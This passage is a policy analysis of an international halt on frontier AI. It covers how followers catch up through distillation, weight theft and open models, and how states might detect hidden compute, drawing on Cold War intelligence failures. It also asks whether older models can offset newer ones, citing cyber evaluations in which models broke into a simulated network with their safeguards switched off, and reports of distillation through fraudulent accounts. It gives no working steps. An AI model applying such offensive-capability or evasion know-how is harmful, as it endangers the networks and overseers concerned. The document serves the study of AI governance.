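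SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* seems to find the opposite. It divides recent history into eras that each begin with an important advance by a leading laboratory, and finds that open models match the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. Both findings can be true, because closed models keep improving during an era. An open model might match the first closed model in four months and still be eight months behind the latest one. SemiAnalysis' measure comes closer to what matters for a halt, because the leader's models would no longer be improving. But the open developers it describes were also free to distil from the model they were trying to match.

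Open weights may become less important if developers stop publishing their best models. Anthropic thought in May that Chinese laboratories were moving towards this, though Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later. If a coalition halted development without China, Chinese companies could keep publishing stronger models, which every other outsider could use.

### How distillation works

A follower can also learn from a model whose weights it doesn't have. It writes many prompts, collects the stronger model's answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest. A follower that has the weights can also train its model to match the probability the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which provides more information per example than the text alone.

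DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how effective distillation can be. DeepSeek first trained a 32-billion-parameter network by large-scale reinforcement learning, after which it solved 47% of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same network on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, it solved 72.6%. R1 and the smaller network were both freely available to DeepSeek, so nobody disputes that this distillation was legitimate. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore bring a model close to its teacher's level cheaply, but it is much less certain to take the model past that level.

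### Theft and people who change jobs

Stealing a model's weights can be quick. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection could transmit in under a day. But stolen weights soon become outdated if the thief cannot improve them. StanislavKrym gives the example of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in 2025. In it, China is about six months behind until it steals a leading American model. The theft cuts the gap to two months, but China still progresses more slowly because it has fewer chips.

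Stolen methods stay useful longer, because a better way of training improves every later model. They are also easier to take, since an engineer who changes employers remembers which ideas worked at scale and which wasted months. tilmanr and Schaeffer also count researchers who return to China and purchases of American training environments (collections of tasks for reinforcement learning) as sources of American-derived capability. I know of no reliable way to measure any of these, and most of the people best placed to try cannot publish.

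### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier on far less compute. In one recent year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Anthropic attributes the Chinese laboratories' ability to keep up to talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation.

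In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. This is good evidence that MiniMax thought the new model was worth copying, but it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens (an invented average), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a pretraining run on 20 trillion. A small amount of data can still have a large effect, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. Anthropic also has an interest in how much these companies are thought to have gained, because it sells Claude and wants tighter controls on China.

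DeepSeek denies deliberately distilling OpenAI's models to build R1's base model. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without intentionally adding synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. This account is plausible because the recent web contains a good deal of AI-written text, but outsiders cannot check it without the training data.

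Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that, by July 2026, prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. This makes it harder to describe Chinese developers as mere copyists, and even Anthropic calls their talent world-class and innovative. But the use of these models is weak evidence of how close Chinese developers are to the frontier, since a company can choose an open model simply because it is cheap and easy to adapt.

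Nobody has measured the share of Chinese capability that comes from distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer call its influence only "plausibly significant", and they single it out partly because they think it is fixable. Gan derived the 81% figure for all kinds of diffusion from an assumed catch-up time, so it isn't a measurement either.

### When the leader stops

A halt would affect each channel differently.

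| Channel | After the leader halts |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Helps up to the level of the models still in service, and little beyond it |
| Theft of weights | Can bring a follower level at once, but no further |
| Open weights | Existing files stay available, and outsiders may publish stronger ones |
| Published methods | Remain useful, though fewer new ones appear |
| Staff movement | May increase as researchers lose their usual work |
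| AI-assisted research | Continues on any model the outsider can run or rent |

Suppose a follower is ten points behind the leader on a capability index and gains ten points a year, four from its own work and six borrowed from the leader. If it kept borrowing at that rate after the leader halted, it would catch up in one year. If all borrowing ended on the day of the halt, it would need two and a half years. Gan's formula gives an answer in between, because borrowing shrinks along with the gap. Once level, the follower gains only four points a year. If the dangerous capability is ten points beyond the leader's level, the follower needs at least three and a half years from the halt to reach it, compared with two at its old pace. If eight of its ten points a year had come from its own work, it could get there in as little as two and a quarter years.

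The share of progress that the follower makes on its own matters most after it has caught up, when it can no longer advance by copying. People who quote the current lead usually ignore this stage, although a halt's success depends on it if the danger lies well beyond today's models.

Before a halt, a government could make distillation harder by requiring AI companies to identify their customers and cut off suspicious ones, but it could not take back answers that followers had already collected. It would also have to keep enforcing these rules during the halt, because the models would stay in service and a follower that was still behind would want to distill them.

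AI-assisted research is the hardest to stop, because an outsider can run an open model on its own chips, where no halting state can switch it off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If such help doubled the follower's own progress from four points a year to eight once it had drawn level, the second ten points would take fifteen months instead of thirty. An outsider may gain less, because Anthropic's researchers had far more compute and better models than most followers do.

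### What would settle how fast a follower moves alone

Researchers could measure the value of distillation fairly directly by training two copies of one open pretrained model with equal compute. One copy would train on answers from the best American models, and the other only on checkable problems and its own attempts. The researchers would then compare the copies on private benchmarks. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes, and with new training methods as well as new data, would also show whether small developers gain as much as large ones.

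Events may provide a rough test of how far outsiders can catch up. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and the American crackdown on distillation. If they do, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, since both are tightening together. Comparing Chinese developers that lose only their rented chips with those that lose only their access to American models would help separate the two effects. Anthropic's six-week delay can't show how followers do without a leader, because it is much too short and other American companies are still releasing models.

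The developers could answer many of these questions from their own records. Chinese companies know how much of their training data came from American models, and American companies know which of their methods nobody else has. Neither has much reason to share this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its loss figures because they show competitors more clearly where it stands.

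## Whether halting states would know how far rivals have got

AI companies publish little about their best methods, and a rival government developing AI in secret would publish even less. Halting states would have to judge its progress largely from indirect evidence. Governments have often had to judge weapons programmes this way, and they have sometimes armed against programmes that barely existed or missed large ones for years.

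### Rivals who were further behind than they seemed

Fear of a German atomic bomb was the main reason the United States began building its own. In 1942 some leaders of the American project thought Germany might be a year ahead. But the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Americans learned this from Alsos, a mission of scientists and soldiers who followed the invasion forces and captured laboratories, papers and physicists. By the end of 1944, captured papers had convinced them that there was no German bomb. The mission's main aim then became keeping German scientists and materials from the Soviet Union, according to War on the Rocks. The American project carried on, and as far as historians know, only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left because the German threat had gone.

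In the mid-1950s, Americans worried about a bomber gap. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past more than once, and American estimates soon projected several hundred by about 1960. The Soviet Union built far fewer. U-2 spy flights over the country, which began in July 1956, gradually revealed this, but by then Congress had added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

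The missile gap was a larger error. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 said that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Historians now think there were four. The 1958 figures were based on what Soviet industry could build, but Soviet leaders had chosen not to build many of their clumsy first model. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that America was well ahead, and some historians think this correction helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

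In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question. International inspectors returned to Iraq that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and American investigators who then searched the country concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

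### Rivals who were further ahead

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, came nearly four years before the date the CIA thought most likely. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this estimate five days before the test. Further analysis had made the estimate more precise but less accurate. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build a bomb.

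The analysts had few sources inside the Soviet Union, so they began with its supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed little rich ore there. The United States and Britain had secured most foreign sources, and export controls were supposed to keep out equipment. Then, in January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. They saw that this did not fit their ore estimate but did not change the estimate. The Soviets were in fact mining usable ore in the Urals.

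The analysts also judged Soviet progress by the American timetable, although the Soviet Union knew that a bomb would work and had spies in the Manhattan Project. Espionage saved it a year or two, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Once the bomb existed, Washington found out quickly, because American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet test. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

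The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden much longer, and it is the closest precedent for a halt. Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and three years later both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but did not grasp the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The United States did not restart its own. It came to no known harm in the two decades it held back while its rival went ahead, though it also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

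Before the Gulf War of 1991, American agencies thought Iraq was probably five to ten years from a nuclear bomb. Afterwards, inspectors found a programme that some of them thought had been within one to three years of success. The target list at the start of the air campaign had two nuclear sites, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty. The agencies erred partly because Iraq was enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s and that few analysts expected anyone to revive. The discovery led to stronger international inspections. It also left analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which probably contributed to their overestimating its weapons programmes in 2002.

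### Which way the errors lean

These seven cases are famous because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often intelligence fails. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes with what later emerged. He writes in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates, though Bollfrass treats Iraq in 2002 as a major exception.

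*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviews six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and finds that most were too pessimistic. This can be true alongside Bollfrass's seemingly opposite finding, because the forecasts Yusuf reviews concern the overall spread of nuclear weapons, while Bollfrass looks at how far particular programmes had got. Governments may expect too many countries to seek the bomb and still underrate the ones that are building it. Bollfrass's finding is more relevant here because halting states would already know that China wants to advance in AI. But the bomber and missile gaps are a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because both were overestimates of a known rival's effort.

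Most of the errors came from filling in missing facts with assumptions. In 1949 analysts assumed that geology and export controls set the pace of Soviet work, and in 1958 that the Soviets would build what they could. Interests mattered too, since the US Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles and usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones. Organisation may also have played a part. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence did well against Germany because Groves controlled the whole effort, while nobody had such control over intelligence on the Soviet bomb. Steury's account gives this some support, since none of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

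### What an AI programme reveals

An AI programme leaves a lot of physical and commercial evidence, but most of it concerns the developer's resources rather than its achievements.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, power equipment, cooling | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Electricity use | The rough size of a site | Whether the site is training models or serving customers |
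| Chip sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has | How many of them work together |
| Hiring and military purchasing | Priorities and areas of interest | Whether the work is succeeding |
| Published models | A minimum level of capability | Better models kept inside, and how anyone trained them |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images much better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or watching what goes on inside finished ones. In April 2025 a company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was still going up in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site that had permits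 for 15. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so images could give early warning of a rival's expansion, but almost no warning of a breakout on chips already installed.

Even in the United States, where companies file permits and talk to the press, analysts struggle to tell who uses a data centre and how much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and can supply its computers with 237 megawatts, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that DeepSeek, in China, published its models without the training code, so outsiders cannot check which chips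 it used.

Better algorithms are the hardest advances to detect. They may exist only in a few files and in the memories of a few researchers, and outsiders would not notice a discovery until it appeared in a product. For example, outsiders could not measure OpenAI's pretraining speed-up until about nine months after it began. A government that kept its best models for its own use could delay such evidence much longer. The purpose of a training run is nearly as hard to establish, because the same cluster could be training a coding assistant or a system meant to automate AI research.

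Judging China's progress mainly by counting its chips is like judging the Soviet Union's by counting its uranium. Chips and uranium both matter and are easier to count than know-how, but a rival may have more than the count suggests, or need less. If a Chinese company released a model that seemed too good for its known chips, it might have distilled an American model, have hidden chips or have found a better method. Each explanation would imply a different breakout time. In 1947, analysts noticed a conflict like this but mistakenly set the awkward evidence aside.

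### Would anyone find a hidden project?

Hidden chips matter most in a mutual halt, where each side has promised to declare its chips. The published estimates are fairly reassuring about large projects. The AI Futures Project's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the United States and China could locate about 98.5% of existing chips under the plan, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The underlying estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

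These small percentages would still amount to between 20,000 and 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 operations would take four years on 20,000 H100-equivalents and about 103 days on 280,000. The deal in the scenario begins in 2029, when the world will have many more chips. The comment gives the hidden project a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection, and with that many it could finish the same run in under three weeks. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on dangerous AI needing far more than one such run, and on the project having too little compute to do its own research quickly. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. One of its authors would worry much more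 about covert projects if the deal began after AI had started to speed up AI research.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more cautious. They expect governments to find most very large sites, especially by combining several kinds of evidence, but think smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with tens of thousands of chips. They warn that this threshold rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The problem also gets worse as algorithms improve.

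If a coalition halted without China, China would have promised nothing, so it could train in large data centres that everyone knew about. The coalition could find every chip and still not know how good China's best internal model was.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good warning system would be wrong often. Suppose that one rival in ten is breaking out, and that the system catches 80% of breakouts but wrongly flags 10% of the other rivals. Among 1,000 rivals, 100 are breaking out and 900 are not. The system flags 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, so the chance that an alarm is right is

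80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47%.

When the system raises no alarm, the chance of a breakout is still 2.4%, because it missed 20 breakouts among the 830 rivals it did not flag. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Breakouts caught | False alarms | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 90 | 47% |
| One rival in 50 is breaking out | 16 of 20 | 98 | 14% |
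| The system wrongly flags only 2% | 80 of 100 | 18 | 82% |
| Two independent systems must both give an alarm | 64 of 100 | 9 | 88% |
| An alarm from either of two systems is enough | 96 of 100 | 171 | 36% |

Requiring two systems to agree makes alarms much more reliable but misses 36 breakouts instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that the two systems' errors are independent, and those of intelligence agencies often aren't. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made its own forecast of the Soviet bomb, but its date of January 1951 was also too late because it relied on the same belief about uranium.

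Restarting on a false alarm could end a halt that was working. The rival would see the halting states racing and might start a breakout it had not planned. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, because the United States developed the bomb against Germany, which wasn't close to having one, and the Soviet Union then built its own. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows the longer a halt lasts. A monitoring system with an independent 10% chance each year of wrongly flagging a peaceful rival is more likely than not to do so within seven years.

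Waiting for better evidence uses up response time, and the earlier example of a nine-month breakout left only one month to spare. But a late warning can still leave enough time to respond. In 1962 the CIA gave no warning that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, but Good Authority points out that the agency's analysts identified them before they were operational. That gave Kennedy time to negotiate.

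How certain a state should be before restarting depends on how much worse a missed breakout would be than a needless restart. After an alarm in the main example, the odds are 90 to 80 against a breakout. If restarting would fully prevent the harm from a real breakout, it is worthwhile when missing one is more than 1.125 times as bad as restarting needlessly. If restarting would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 2.25 times. People who think that no state can hold back would probably act on most alarms, while people who think that a second superintelligence project only adds to the danger would act on almost none. Better intelligence would reduce the number of disputed alarms but would not settle that disagreement.

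### How to get better estimates

Inspections seem to help even when inspectors see only part of a programme. Bollfrass found that estimates were more accurate where international inspections of civilian nuclear technology were stricter, because inspectors make secret work harder to hide. Diplomatic commitments also helped, because a government's refusal to accept a restriction showed which options it wanted to keep. Estimates were usually worse for programmes that bought a lot from abroad, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring China's progress from trade in chips.

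People inside a programme can reveal what satellites cannot, as Pasechnik did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to gain confidence that no secret development is under way. Records from the companies that supply data centres could also expose undeclared sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because these buildings need many specialised parts besides chips. Someone has to compare this evidence with the chip counts and be willing to revise the counts when the two disagree. After the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence blamed the "almost total failure" on estimates based on geology alone.

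Analysts can also learn how far to trust their own confidence. If a general puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses, nobody can tell whether the judgement was bad or the general was unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, explains that the usual solution is to assess many judgements at once. When an analyst gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen.

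American analysts may have become better at judging other countries' nuclear intentions by checking their predictions against what happened. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of those intentions made between 1957 and 1966, and finds that nearly 80% of those it could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early failures. Nuclear analysts often waited years to find out whether they were right, but AI analysts could find out every few months by predicting when Chinese developers will release their next models and how those models will score on private tests. A halting government would want its analysts to have a good record on such predictions before it had to rely on them, though that record would not prove that they could judge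 a secret project.

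## Whether the AI that a halt permits can offset rivals' advances

If states that had halted learned that a rival had pulled ahead, they might not have to restart, because a halt would still leave them a great deal of AI. Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to preserve access to today's beneficial uses, and hope its research bans will hardly affect fields outside AI. Some people think halting states could stay secure and prosperous by using existing models everywhere and building new tools for defence, medicine and industry.

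A state could try to make up for a rival's better models in three ways. It could run more copies of weaker AI, for instance by having a thousand copies of an old model search its software for flaws. It could build specialised systems that beat general ones at a single task, such as designing proteins. Or it could adopt defences that don't depend on AI, such as stronger encryption.

The claim that permitted AI can offset rivals' advances is most plausible for the period before a rival reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues define it, could destroy humanity, better tools would probably do little against it.

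### The case for tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, is one of the main advocates of tool AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* argues for more powerful and more trustworthy tools instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an interview for TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he defines AGI by three properties: intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance, generality across many domains, and the autonomy to pursue goals independently. A protein-folding program has the first property in its own field but lacks the other two.

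Aguirre argues that systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once should wait until somebody can guarantee that they are secure. According to the website for the essay, Keep the Future Human, people can't prevent AI from being built and used, and shouldn't, because it offers tremendous benefits. If most of those benefits come without combining all three traits, a country that halts gives up much less than it seems to. But the argument is mainly about safety and benefits, and it leaves open whether a country with only AI tools could protect itself from one that had gone further.

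Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models stayed about equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers with nine times China's compute. Parrack thinks this is enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

During a halt, however, the two countries' models would be equally capable only at the moment China caught up. After that, the value of having nine times as many workers would depend on how many copies of an old model it takes to do the work of one copy of a new model.

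### What newer models could do that older ones could not

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it planted none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both Astra models broke in on every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

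| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, though without login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but fewer ways in. The models had no internet access.

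None of this explains why Sol failed where the others succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so the gap may partly reflect Sol being a cheaper model, as well as a few months of progress.

Running the older Astra model for longer can make up for its lower quality, but the same job would cost about 2.6 times as much as with the newer one. If cost is a fair guide to compute, a nine-to-one compute advantage over China would in effect shrink to 3.5 to one after China made one improvement of that size and 1.4 to one after two, and China would be ahead after a third. The older model would also take 27 hours longer, which matters if the other side is repairing its defences in the meantime.

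The security company Irregular found much smaller gaps when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against Sol's 85%. Gaps this small can determine whether a long attack succeeds. If an attack took 20 successive steps, a model with a 94% chance of completing each step would finish only 29% of the time, and one with an 85% chance would finish 4% of the time. But if the model noticed every failed step and could retry it once, those figures would rise to 93% and 63%.

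Irregular found the two models almost equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. A security team that watches its network closely may therefore keep much of its value against the newer model, but Zero Energy had no such team. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI's network was compromised despite following many good defensive practices. The results probably differ because the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", or because of the foothold.

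Outside security, the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports rates of 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a person charges $1,000 for a project, and a customer always tries a $50 AI attempt first and hires the person only if it fails. The average project then costs $837 with Opus 5.5 and $637 with Fable 5.2. A country limited to Opus 5.5 would pay about 31% more for the same work, which would seriously handicap its exporters but not cause a collapse.

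### When more copies are enough

Anthropic also compares Fable 5.2 with its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The security and protein design figures are for Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, the versions with advanced cyber and biology capabilities that Anthropic offers to approved users. If we treat each score as the chance of succeeding at a typical task, the last column below shows how many independent attempts the older model would need to have the same chance of at least one success as the newer model has in a single attempt.

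| Test | Older model | Newer model | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 79.1% | 85.1% | 2 |
| Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 89.6% | 2 |
| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3 |
| Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4 |

Nine times the compute would be enough for every row. But the calculation assumes that failures are random and that someone can tell a success from a failure. If Fable 5.1 fails a freelance project because it lacks a skill, it will keep failing however many times it tries. And if it succeeds once in three attempts, a person still has to review all three to find the one that worked.

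Sol's record on Zero Energy doesn't show whether it failed through bad luck or lack of ability. Even a dozen failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker, who needs only one success, would get at least one 37% of the time with nine attempts and 90% of the time with 45. But if Sol couldn't do the kind of original security research that AISI saw in the Astra models, running more copies would achieve nothing.

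The need for a clear sign of success favours attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker knows at once whether an exploit works, whereas a defender often can't tell whether a measure has helped. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon also worries about mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action. This is a good objection to Parrack's idea of using several defenders for every attacker, because the defenders might spend much of their time waiting for a person to approve their proposals.

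It applies less to fixing software before an attack, because developers can reproduce a flaw, write a patch and test it away from live systems. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026. A halting state could keep doing this with the models it had, but it could not easily fix flaws that those models never find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each model finds the share in the table. If the newer model finds everything the older one does, 113 flaws remain for a rival to exploit after the halting state has fixed every flaw it can find. If the older model instead misses flaws at random, a second search brings its total to about 953, more than the newer model finds in one search.

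Running more copies of a permitted AI helps most where answers are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. Software patching meets both conditions, and so does drug discovery until laboratories have no time to test more candidates. Live network defence is a poor fit, and military planning is the worst, because a commander gets one attempt at a battle and may not learn which of a hundred plans was best.

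### Specialised systems, and when they stop being tools

A specialised system can beat a general one with far less compute, as chess programs have long done. But such a system would offset a rival's advance only if the rival couldn't use it too. A general agent can run a chess program, a protein-folding program or a program that finds software flaws, so a rival that copied the halting states' tools would have those tools and a better agent to use them. This hardly matters in medicine, where both sides gain from a cure, but in defence the halting states would have to keep their best tools secret.

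States that halt would also have to train new specialised systems within the terms of the halt. Many useful tools need much less computation than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, but ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, took slightly more. Unless the treaty made exceptions, a limit meant for general AI could therefore restrict some of the specialised systems meant to compensate for the halt. Keeping up in robotics may be even harder, since a general model's simulated robotics score more than doubled from one version to the next.

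A strong defensive system may not still count as a tool. Aguirre told TWiT that today's systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", but a network defence that waited to be asked would be too slow against an attacker working at machine speed. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, which would require considerable autonomy and intelligence. The agents could still pass Aguirre's test if they understood only networks. But attackers also use forged invoices, stolen identities and persuasive phone calls, and learning to recognise each additional threat would make the agents more general.

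An AI system limited to a narrow subject may still be unsafe. A system that only wrote and tested code would be narrow by some definitions, but it could do much of the work of building a more capable model. A halt would need rules about what a tool may be used for as well as how many subjects it covers.

Running more copies of existing models raises a similar problem. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. It is already fairly intelligent, general and autonomous. A halt that left it in service would provide the AI workers that Parrack's argument depends on, but some advocates of tool AI might think the halt came too late. If governments restricted such models to supervised use, they would offset less of their rivals' advances.

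### Defences that do not depend on AI

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers found them while testing unreleased models, but the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

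This is evidence for both sides. If American companies had halted earlier and a rival had continued, the rival might have found the weaknesses first and kept them secret. The companies write that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

But a state doesn't need a better model to protect itself. The newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. A state that had switched to them would be protected from this discovery whichever country made it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. A whole country would take longer, and switching can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded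 and might decrypt later.

No one knows whether the new standards will survive the next generation of AI, either. As the companies point out, people come to trust a cryptographic system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. During a halt, the strongest attempts might come from rivals, who would have strong reason to keep a success secret.

Ordinary security measures should also keep some of their value. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Organisations that patched promptly would have stopped many of the attacks. Zero Energy shows the limits of this advice, because its designers had followed much of it. After that result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*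 (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Offline backups, and staff who can run a power station by hand, would limit the damage after an attacker got in, but not prevent it.

### Tests that would settle it

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether the AI that a halt permits can offset rivals' advances. AISI measured how well old and new models attack, but halting states need to know how well old models defend against attacks by new ones. Researchers could run most tests of this defense with models that exist today.

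| Field | Test | The offset works if |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Give an older model nine times the compute to find and fix a program's flaws, then let a newer model attack it | The newer model finds almost nothing it can exploit |
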